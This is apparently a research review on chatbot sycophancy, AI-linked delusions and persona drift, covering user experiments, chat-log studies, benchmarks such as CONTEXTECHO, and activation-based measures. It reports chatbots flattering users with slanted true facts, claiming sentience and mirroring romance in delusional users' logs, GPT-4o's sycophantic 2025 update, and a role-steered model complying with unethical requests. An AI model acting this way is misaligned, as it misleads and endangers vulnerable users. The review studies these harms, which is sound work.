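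Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts only partly helps. When Dana accuses her colleague, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of two true facts points against him, and a chatbot that flatters her without lying will always choose such a fact. An impartial chatbot would give her a fact against him only 40% of the time.

#### When the user knows about the flattery

Suppose Dana knows that the chatbot may flatter her, but not how often. She starts by thinking that every value of π from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If she accuses her colleague and the chatbot agrees, she reasons that it might have agreed anyway, so her odds rise by a factor of 1.14 instead of 1.5. That raises her belief from 50% to 53%.

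She can still go wrong, because a run of agreement could mean either that the chatbot is flattering her or that it is honest and she is right. A chatbot that flatters moderately contradicts her often enough to seem honest, so she trusts its agreement more than she should. In the simulations, informed users went catastrophically wrong significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels, the flattery became obvious and they stopped listening. A truthful flatterer was harder to detect than one that made things up, and more dangerous for informed users.

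But these risks are small. If a perfect reasoner starts at 50% and understands how the chatbot works, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she thought possible. A naive user's risk goes up to one in two. So in this model a warning removes most of the risk, and the "ideal" user who spirals so easily is ideal except in her trust in the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters when a billion people use chatbots, which is fair.

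Real people may benefit less from a warning. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, suspected at some point that his chatbot was flattering him but kept spiralling. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) randomly gave some people a general warning before an AI tried to change their minds, and the warning helped protect them. However, people who know that someone wants to change their mind have a reason to resist, and they may not see one when a chatbot agrees with them.

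#### What the result depends on

The naive user's trust is the most important assumption. The model also assumes that each reply is independent evidence, although real chatbots often repeat an argument in different words, and a careful person would count that argument only once.

The user also hears only from the chatbot. Suppose that after every reply Dana heard one honest fact from her sister, as likely to be right as the chatbot's facts. With π at 0.8, she would then have to be 65% sure of the falsehood, instead of 52.5%, before the conversations tended to move her further from the truth. This modest improvement would do little for someone who is already convinced. But it suggests that a study of beliefs should also record whom people talk to, since Dana now calls her sister half as often.

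Starting the user closer to the truth, or requiring more than 99% confidence, makes spirals rarer but doesn't change which chatbots are worse.

### What happens when people try it

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar mechanism on 557 people with a guessing game. An AI showed each person the numbers 2-4-6 and asked what rule the numbers followed. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be correct and saw another sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a narrower rule, such as "goes up by two", is a natural guess. The groups differed in how the AI chose the next sequence.

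| How the AI chose | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that obeyed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot, GPT-5.1, had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. The AI could mislead people without showing them anything false, like the truthful flatterer in the model.

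A fifth group used an AI that was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, but not how to choose sequences. In that group 11.8% found the rule, twice the default rate, which is weak evidence that the choice of evidence matters more than praise. More people failed to give a final confidence rating in the random group (16%) than in the group whose guesses the AI confirmed (2%), but the missing ratings are far too few to explain a gap of 66 points. The bigger limitation is that the task was a puzzle with nothing at stake, which the median participant finished in under six minutes.

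#### Sycophantic advice that brought people together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a very different result. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger or what a taxpayer owes. For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to go straight to their final choice, talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

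The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. On questions with correct answers, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, and they were more confident. By the test described above, this looks more like learning than like having their own views repeated to them. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

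Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, leaving people about as far apart as if they had not talked to a chatbot. The researchers think users expect some flattery and discount it, as the informed user does in the model. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who used it less.

The two experiments' findings can be reconciled because they used different comparisons. Batista and Griffiths compared a default chatbot with unbiased evidence, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared one with no advice. Slanted advice can be worse than impartial advice but better than none, especially when 38% of what the chatbot says contradicts the user. In the guessing game, people whose AI followed their guesses saw little or no evidence against those guesses.

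Neither experiment shows what happens when someone raises the same grievance forty times. People in the decision experiment spent a few minutes on each unfamiliar problem and never returned to it. The spiral in the model needs many rounds on one question, with each answer shaping what the user says next.

### Beliefs over several weeks

Few trials have followed people's beliefs for longer than a week. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the most thorough, an eight-week experiment in which 3,160 American voters used a chatbot service the researchers had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. These chatbots were told to argue only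 when the subject came up naturally, for instance in a conversation about jobs. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot.

After eight weeks, the secret persuasion had moved people by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also asked one question about basic income in each of seven weekly surveys. The estimated effect never exceeded 0.023 standard deviations and showed no clear growth. The margin of error was about ±0.04, so a gradual build-up to 0.1 would have been visible.

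The main obstacle was that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never mentioned it to 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade. Even among the rest, the estimated effect was only 0.068. People who had talked about suitable subjects more often before the experiment heard roughly twice as many arguments, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to have very little effect on what people believe.

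This is good evidence against the kind of drift in which a company quietly nudges its users towards an opinion, but much weaker evidence about sycophancy. Dana brings up her colleague herself, so her chatbot doesn't have to find a chance to raise the subject, and it agrees with her, whereas the chatbot in the experiment argued back. Nobody seems to have run an equally long trial with a sycophantic chatbot, asking users each week about the matters they bring to it.

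More evidence may come soon. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset of persuasive conversations between 770 Italian adults and an AI, held in four waves, with persuasion measured after each session. The British trial also included weekly attempts to persuade people about moral dilemmas and charitable donations, and Kirk and colleagues plan to report those results separately.

#### Is the AI conscious?

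At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how conscious AI assistants had seemed during their interactions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those given the relationship-seeking AI answered 11 points higher than those given the colder one. The researchers also asked whether AI assistants really are conscious, along with related questions such as whether they feel pleased when thanked. The gap on those questions was 4.9 points. Most participants in both groups still believed that AI is not truly conscious.

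The researchers asked these questions only once, at the end of the month, so both figures are differences between randomly assigned groups, not rises over time. The relationship-seeking AI might have raised people's belief in AI consciousness, the colder one might have lowered it, or both might have happened.

Nobody knows the correct answers to these questions, so nobody can compute a Brier score. But the two AIs were the same model set to different levels of friendliness, so participants had little extra reason to think the friendlier one was conscious, and almost no reason to change their view of AI assistants in general. The 4.9-point gap is probably a change in belief caused by the AI's manner rather than by good reasons.

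In the separate study of people who had only one session, the gap in the belief that AI really is conscious was 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. That fits the idea that such beliefs need repeated exposure. But these people answered a month later, so a brief effect could have faded.

### What chat logs from people with delusions show

Researchers can't ethically try to give people delusions, so they have to study severe cases through existing records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is based on the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. One of them died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model is known.

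The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "chatbot claims to be sentient" or "user expresses isolation". A language model then applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. On a test sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority judgment of human raters 78% of the time, but it was much less reliable on some codes. For example, the researchers read all 133 messages it had flagged as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

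Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic.

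These percentages can't show how common AI-related delusions are. Moore and colleagues recruited people who said they had been harmed and dropped any logs without signs of delusion, and nobody knows how many users the 19 came from. Without logs from unaffected users, the study also can't show how delusional conversations differ from others. Perhaps chatbots tell ordinary users just as often that their ideas are of historic importance, and most of them dismiss it. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same codes to logs from similar people who used chatbots as heavily and stayed well.

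#### Is "AI psychosis" the right name?

Newspapers often call such cases "AI psychosis". Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than a diagnosis. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue that the popular term covers too much. One published definition includes any psychiatric symptom that starts or gets worse after intense use of AI. By that definition, someone whose anxiety keeps them awake after long chats has AI psychosis, even if they haven't lost touch with reality.

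The term also groups people by what their delusions are about. Someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on them may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and these need different treatment. Nielsen and Osler similarly argue that believing a chatbot is a god is a very old kind of delusion with a new subject. As with "dependence", the label is a poor guide to what a study measured. It is safer to record the particular belief, how firmly the person holds it and what it leads them to do.

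Nielsen and Osler suggest that another effect, which they call existential drift, may be new. Talking to an agreeable chatbot can feel like checking your views with someone else, so you may feel in touch with a shared reality while withdrawing into a private one. This could happen without any delusional beliefs, and researchers would miss it if they only asked people how likely they think certain claims are. The idea is philosophical and untested, but researchers could begin to test it by asking people who else they have discussed a belief with and whether they expect those people to agree.

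#### Who leads whom?

A chatbot may merely echo a delusion that the user already has, or it may help to build the delusion. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using logs from what appear to be the same 19 people. Their model uses earlier delusional messages to predict whether each new message will endorse a delusion. Each earlier message adds some influence, which fades at a rate that the model estimates from the data.

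A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs far better than one in which chatbots only echoed their users. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's reply, but this effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it became the larger effect after about two turns.

Better prediction doesn't prove that chatbots caused the delusions. For example, if someone hasn't slept for three nights, their messages may grow stranger for hours, and the chatbot's replies may reflect this before the user's next message does. The data also cover only 19 people, all of whom became delusional, so the model can't show how the same chatbots affect anyone else.

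The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's effect on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional. If that is right, starting a new session might help more than arguing with the chatbot in the old one, because the new session's context won't contain those messages unless a memory feature restores them.

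## Testing whether a model's persona shifts

Suppose Dana's chatbot answers her more tenderly one evening in May than it did in March. The change may come from the long conversation that evening, from stored notes about her sister and her bad nights, or from a new model that the company introduced in April. Dana can't tell these causes apart, though each has a different remedy: starting a new session, clearing the chatbot's memory or complaining to the company.

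A researcher with direct access to the model can separate them by changing one and keeping the other two the same.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The conversation that comes before the question | Model version; memory off |
| Memory | The stored notes about the user | Model version; a new session for each test |
| New version | The model | The saved conversation and the notes |

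After each change, the researcher puts the same probes to the model, meaning fixed questions whose answers are easy to compare.

### Copying a conversation to test it

In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues ran an early test of long contexts by having copies of LLaMA-2-70B, an open-weight model, talk to each other. They found significant drift within eight rounds, according to Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). Li's team suspected that the model gives less weight to the instructions at the start of a context as the conversation grows. If so, drift should build up gradually.

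Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, looked for drift in real work. They collected 57 long sessions from 29 volunteers who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, programs in which a model writes and runs code on the user's behalf. Most of the sessions were software projects, and the longest had 2,484 messages from the user. The test has five steps:

1. Copy the session up to a chosen point.
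2. On the copy, tell the model to set its task aside, and ask it one probe, such as what its favourite programming language is.
3. Save the answer and discard the copy, so that the question can't affect the rest of the session.
4. Ask the same question after filler, which is meaningless placeholder text with the same number of characters and turns.
5. Have another model, the judge, score both answers from 0 to 3 without knowing which came after the filler.

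An answer gets 3 if it sounds like a cautious assistant that says it has no personal preferences, and 0 if it states a preference outright. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said after filler that it had no favourites in the way humans do, but halfway through a real session it picked Python because the feedback is instant.

The drift gap compares the two conditions:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

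A positive gap means that the real session made the model sound less like an assistant. The filler is needed because any long text might change a model's answers. Here is an invented example with the five probes that the researchers relied on most:

| Probe | After filler | After the real session |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite programming language | 3 | 0 |
| A frustrating bug it has dealt with | 3 | 2 |
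| The most beautiful kind of code | 2 | 2 |
| Whether it gets tired of bugs | 2 | 2 |
| What it would redesign in itself | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | **2.4** | **1.6** |

The drift gap is 0.8, and 0.6 of that comes from the question about programming languages. With so few questions, researchers should look at each answer as well as the average.

#### What 23 models did

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations on one coding session of 9,643 steps, where a step is a message from the user or the agent. They measured nearly all the models at 12 points in the session. Seventeen models had a gap of at least 0.30, a tenth of the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the largest, at 0.83, while GPT-5 had 0.28 and Llama 3.3 had almost none. Neither the company that made a model nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of its gap.

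The real session changed how the models talked about themselves but did not cause general confusion. On plain factual questions, such as what 7 times 8 is, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested.

A gap of zero can be misleading, though. Llama 3.3 scored about 2.6 in both conditions, so it sounded like an assistant throughout. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.9 in both, so it already talked freely about its preferences after filler and had little room to drift further. Its manner still changed in another way. When the team asked for a single computer command and nothing else, its typical reply was nearly eight times as long after the real session as after filler.

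The scale also depends on how the benchmark defines an assistant. A provider may be happy for its model to name a favourite programming language, and would then not see a low score as a fault.

Another problem is that Claude wrote the agent's side of this session. When GPT-5 or Gemini continued it, the context presented Claude's replies as the model's own, so some of the measured drift may be imitation of Claude's style. Nobody has yet run all 23 models on sessions they produced themselves.

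#### Early, and then flat

If drift built up with the length of a conversation, the gap should start small and grow, which mostly didn't happen. Early in the same session, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after five steps but reached 0.68 by step 25. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5, and Opus 4.1 never showed a clear shift.

The larger test, with Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, had the same pattern. The gap was there at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through each session, and shrank slightly afterwards.

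Compressing the context didn't reliably undo the shift either. When a coding session gets too long, the program replaces the earlier part with a summary. This happened 169 times in the 57 sessions, and the average gap changed by only 0.03 afterward, a change the researchers had decided in advance was too small to matter.

These results cast doubt on the idea that drift is slow. If a model settles into a new manner within a few dozen messages, comparing week eight with week one can miss the shift, as it would have missed people's early change of view in the British trial. The baseline for persona drift should be the model's manner in a fresh chat, before the user says anything substantive.

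However, the evidence against a slow build-up is weaker than the evidence for an early shift. The main tests gave the model a fixed window of around 30,000 characters instead of the whole session so far, so late snapshots didn't contain more text than early ones. Ding and colleagues also ran a version with the full text and found a change of 0.01 from start to end, with a margin of error of about 0.18 either way. That result doesn't rule out a rise as large as the average gap, which was 0.165 for Sonnet 5.

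The team also shuffled the real sessions and, separately, swapped in sessions from unrelated projects. Both versions shifted the model's manner about as much as the right session did. So the shift seems to depend on the kind of text in the context and little on the particular history. In Dana's case, this would mean her chatbot became more tender as her conversations moved from spreadsheets to her sister, and another user's conversations about a family quarrel would have had the same effect. A researcher could test this by asking the probe questions after Dana's conversations, after a stranger's equally personal ones, and after filler text.

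#### The choice of judge

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did most of the scoring. When judges from five model families scored answers from the 57-session test, the average gap ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 depending on the judge. The lowest figure came from a GPT model, whose scores indicated that real work had made Sonnet 5 sound slightly more like an assistant. Across all five judges, the gap was 0.037, about 1% of the scale.

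The test, then, can't establish any meaningful drift in Sonnet 5. The differences between models are more reliable, because every judge found bigger gaps for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Anyone using this method should keep the same judge throughout, compare models instead of reporting absolute levels, and add a measure that needs no judge, such as reply length.

Small samples made the judges seem to disagree more than they did. With five answers per condition, the gap for Haiku 4.5 was +0.80 when Sonnet 4.6 judged and −0.20 when GPT-5 judged. With 125, the gaps were +0.90 and +0.82. Larger samples are affordable, since 300 scored answers in one of the team's later experiments cost $17.58.

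#### Is coding a good stand-in for companionship?

In a coding session, most of the text is files, error messages and the model's reports on its work. The user rarely confides anything, and the model has little reason to comfort or flatter. Dana's conversations are shorter, far more emotional and spread over many sessions, so they could produce more drift, less drift or a different kind.

A month of confiding in a model might well shift its persona more than debugging does. Earlier work on the Assistant Axis, a measure taken from inside a model, found more drift when people were vulnerable or asked the model about itself than when they were coding. Ding and colleagues also asked models about their relationship with the user, such as whether the two were friends. Among six models that drifted, the gap on these questions was 0.63, compared with 0.09 on questions such as what the model's name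 was, even though the preceding conversations were no more intimate than debugging.

But probes about programming languages would miss the changes that matter most to someone like Dana. Her chatbot could keep denying that it has favourites while agreeing with everything she says about her colleague. A version of the test for companionship would need probes that contain a doubtful claim, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel, and a scale for how far the model accepts it.

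### Distance from the first answer

A judge has to decide in advance what drift looks like. An alternative is to measure how far a later answer has moved from the model's first answer to the same question, in any direction. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text:

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

A₀ is the answer before the conversation starts, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E turns each answer into an embedding. The cosine (cos) of the two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have little in common. Drift is 1 minus the cosine, so a cosine of 0.92 gives a drift of 0.08.

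Luo and Laban applied the formula to a model playing a client with an invented life, who talks to a second model playing an adviser. They asked the client at intervals about its concerns, emotions and motivation. Part of the drift came from how the software labelled the transcript. When they relabelled every message as the client's own or its partner's, emotional drift fell by 0.03 to 0.04, depending on the model.

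The relabelling also eliminated "echoing", where the client starts to talk like the adviser. Human raters found echoing in 82% of sampled conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini before the change, and in none afterwards. Anyone who suspects persona drift in a product should therefore check how it stores and labels past messages before attributing the drift to the relationship.

The distance takes little compute and needs no scale, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. A chatbot that has become colder and one that has become more flattering could both score 0.08. Researchers may also mistake a sensible update for drift, as when a client has stopped worrying about a problem because the adviser solved it. They could use filler text here too, to measure and subtract the distance that any long conversation produces.

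### Where conversations between models end up

Models that talk to each other for long enough often settle into a characteristic way of talking, which researchers call an attractor state. The best-known case is Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of it, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages consisting mostly of symbols. This may have happened because each copy responded with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown.

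Ko and Geiping studied this with 20-turn debates between two copies of the same model on 20 controversial topics. Every pair started from the same opening statement, but each pair's replies gradually moved into a region of their own. To check that these regions were distinct, the researchers divided the distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final replies, using squared distances for both. The ratio was between 1.5 and 4.1 for every model compared. A ratio above 1 means that the distance to the nearest other model's final replies is greater than the spread of the model's own.

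When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's region. Claude Haiku shifted its partners strongly but moved little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily shifted by its partners.

In these debates, the change built up over the conversation, unlike in the coding sessions. This may be because each model's reply is the other's next input, so a small tendency can grow from turn to turn, whereas a coding agent keeps getting new material from files and error messages. Dana's conversations are somewhere in between. She confides more when the chatbot is tender, but what she writes also depends on her sister, her job and her moods. People are less predictable than a copy of the model, so these debates can't show where a conversation with a person will end up.

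### Reminding the model who it is

If text in the context can shift a model's persona, more text may shift it back. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens (words or parts of words) that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then showed it how to give a one-line answer. In ten test sessions with Sonnet 5, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. The effect was still strong about 100 messages later.

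Similar exchanges about unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised the score to around 2, so any orderly interruption produced some of the improvement. Repeating the instruction once at the start of the context and once just before the question worked as well as the special exchange.

It is also doubtful that the reminder restored the model's persona. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler and 2.77 after the reminder, which made it far more reserved than it had ever been by default. A model that says it has no preferences when asked, just after reading that it has none, is following an instruction. These probes can't measure whether it would also flatter less.

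*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing and content of reminders. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four models played students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day. After every four turns, four judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student had lost most of the assigned character by the end.

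| What the model received | How much more slowly the character faded |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder of its persona | 22–27% |
| The full persona description again | 35–38% |
| A new instruction about the behaviours that had faded | 87% |

Sending reminders only after the ratings had moved worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule, and it typically took four or five reminders instead of three. A provider that wants to use reminders can therefore start with a fixed schedule, which is simpler.

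The 87% calls for some caution because a monitoring model wrote those instructions after reading the student's scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success. The instructions may have improved those symptoms and little else.

In this experiment the persona faded steadily, whereas the coding agents changed early and then stopped changing. One likely reason is that a model playing a student with ADHD has to keep overriding its usual manner, and the later messages contained few cues to the role. Characters on companion apps are also assigned roles, and might slowly turn back into ordinary assistants. Dana's chatbot drifts the other way, since it began as an ordinary assistant and is becoming less like one. A company should know which kind of drift it is worried about before it writes a reminder.

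### Testing memory

Memory is more likely than context to cause slow drift, because it grows from week to week, while the context resets with each session. Researchers can test this by giving the same model the same requests with memory on and with memory off.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) compared a chatbot that could consult its summaries of earlier sessions with one that wrote the same kind of summaries but could not consult them. The study used 300 simulated users over 80 sessions each. Another model played the users, whose age, income, health insurance and 21 other attributes came from US census records. The researchers then checked how many of the user's attributes a model could correctly infer from everything on record.

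By the later sessions, the record contained more information about users whose chatbot had consulted its memory, and the difference generally grew over time. But with one model, the record contained less about these users for about the first half of the 80 sessions, because their conversations were shorter. A ten-session study of that model would have found the opposite of the long-term effect.

The researchers traced the effect to the chatbot's replies. In their opening messages, users revealed facts about themselves at nearly the same rate whether memory was on or off. In later messages, after the chatbot had answered, 18.5% stated or confirmed such a fact with memory on and 12.1% with it off. More than a third of the replies with memory on mentioned or assumed something from an earlier session, and users often confirmed it. The chatbot then stored the confirmation and used it again.

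The team tested whether this loop reinforced itself by removing all mentions of some attributes from the chatbot's replies for ten sessions. Disclosure of those attributes fell by about twice as much as the effect on single replies would predict. When the chatbot was instructed not to state or assume personal facts unless the user raised them, the record revealed only about as much as it did without memory, and the replies remained about as helpful.

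The users were simulated, but a pilot with eight real people had similar results. For all eight, a model inferred more new attributes when memory was on.

The experiment measured what users reveal, but researchers could easily adapt it to test persona by copying the conversation after every fifth session and running persona probes on the copy with and without the notes. This would isolate the notes' direct effect on the chatbot's manner. Memory can also affect that manner indirectly, by leading people to say more personal things, which then change how the chatbot replies. To capture both effects, researchers have to run whole relationships in parallel, some with memory and some without, as Kaneko and colleagues did.

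Memory doesn't necessarily make a chatbot warmer. In Wu, Deng and colleagues' *LifeSide* (2026), a test of AI companions with simulated users, looking up pieces of a user's history lowered a model's empathy scores. In the British trial, memory made little difference to how people felt about the AI.

### When the company changes the model

A new version can change a chatbot's persona overnight for everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and it began to withdraw the update the next day.

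OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, combined to cause this. One was an extra training reward for replies that users had given a thumbs-up, and such a reward tends to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the withdrawal, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens broadly.

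OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good before its release, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. None of the release tests measured sycophancy.

A better test would replay saved conversations to the old and new versions and compare their next replies. In some of these conversations, the user should be angry, mistaken or about to do something rash. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and says it will block a release over personality problems.

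Testing new versions in fresh chats isn't enough, because an update can also change how much a model shifts during long use. Ding and colleagues added three newer models to their benchmark in September 2026. Two of them have direct predecessors in the earlier tests:

| Company | Drift gap, older version | Drift gap, newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 0.04 | Opus 5: 1.20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0.49 | GPT-6: 0.01 |

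Each figure comes from ten coding sessions, scored by Sonnet 4.6. The third new model, Claude Fable 5.1, had a gap of 0.16. The changes between versions within each company are much larger than the disagreement between judges over Sonnet 5, so the scoring is unlikely to explain them. An Opus user who switched versions could therefore have found that the model's manner changed far more during a long session, while a GPT user could have found that it changed far less.

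Researchers can make these comparisons only while both versions are available, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Researchers who can't control which version they test should therefore run their probes every week and save the answers.

#### How users react

Some users grieve when a chatbot's persona changes overnight. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard studied 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates: Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023 and ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 in August 2025.

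| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after it | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mention mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

People wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. The updates came on known dates, so the sudden change in mood is good evidence that the updates caused it. The study counted posts, which are a poor measure of how many users were upset because an unpopular update gives unhappy people a reason to write. De Freitas also points out that Reddit users are probably heavier chatbot users than most and that words such as "depressed" are not a diagnosis.

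Giving people more choice about an update may not ease their grief. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a small study of posts about GPT-4o's replacement. People who felt more strongly that the switch had been forced on them were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, but the share expressing grief stayed between 13% and 17% regardless of how forced the switch seemed.

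Many users try to undo an update themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people with ChatGPT companions wrote new instructions to bring back the old behaviour, or moved the companion to another company's chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o at home when OpenAI was retiring it in early 2026. These efforts can hide the effects of an update. If Dana spends a week getting the new model to behave like the old one, a test of her chatbot at the end of that week may find no change. Researchers should therefore save users' custom instructions along with the model's answers, and ask users what they did in response to a recent update.

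## Reading persona shift from inside the model

When a persona is judged by its replies, the result depends on the judge, and five judges gave five different figures for Sonnet 5. Researchers who can run a model themselves can also read its activations, the numbers that the British team altered to make its chatbot friendlier.

Many traits seem to correspond to a direction in the model's activations, so that the more a reply shows the trait, the further its activations lie along that direction. Researchers find the direction by averaging the activations for replies that show the trait and for replies that don't, then subtracting the second average from the first.

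Suppose a model had only two activations per reply, where real models have thousands. Replies in its default manner average (7, 6), and replies in which it plays a character average (1, −2). The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so the direction v is (0.6, 0.8). The score of any reply h is its projection onto v:

score = h · v = 0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number

The average default reply scores 9 and the average role-playing reply scores −1. Here are some invented replies to Dana:

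| What Dana wrote about | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet | (8, 5) | 8.8 |
| A quarrel with her sister | (5, 2) | 4.6 |
| An email to translate into French | (11, 3) | 9.0 |

The reply about her sister is about halfway to role-play. The translation is even further from the average default reply, but the difference is at right angles to v, so its score is the same as the default's. One number per turn is easy to track because it leaves out every other change.

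### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a direction of this kind for three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under five versions of the instructions. They also collected answers in the model's default manner. After discarding answers in which the model had not taken on its role, they averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average of the fully played roles.

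Subtracting one group from another always produces a direction, even if it is meaningless, so Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models. Evaluators and consultants were towards one end, ghosts and bards were towards the other, and the default persona was close to one extreme.

Moving the activations along the axis also changed behaviour. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When its activations were pushed away from the Assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

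To see how the score moves during a conversation, the researchers had another model play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default in coding and writing conversations, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and those about the AI's own nature. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

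The average at each turn includes only the conversations that lasted that long, so some of the downward trend could reflect which conversations kept going.

### Is the model drifting, or the conversation?

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position relative to the Assistant depends mostly on what the user has just written, and much less on where the model was before. They turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings and used them to predict the score of the reply that followed. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in scores, but only 10% of the variance in how much the score had changed since the previous reply. This suggests a simpler process than the one implied by Anthropic's summary of the study, which says that emotional and philosophical conversations caused models to "steadily drift away" from the Assistant, as if each turn carried the model a little further.

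If they are right, Dana's chatbot is tender after a message about her sister and would be businesslike again after a question about a spreadsheet. Qwen shifted in this way in one of their case studies. Told to play a broker of inside information, it began far from the Assistant end and complied with unethical requests. A run of ordinary how-to questions brought its score back to the usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

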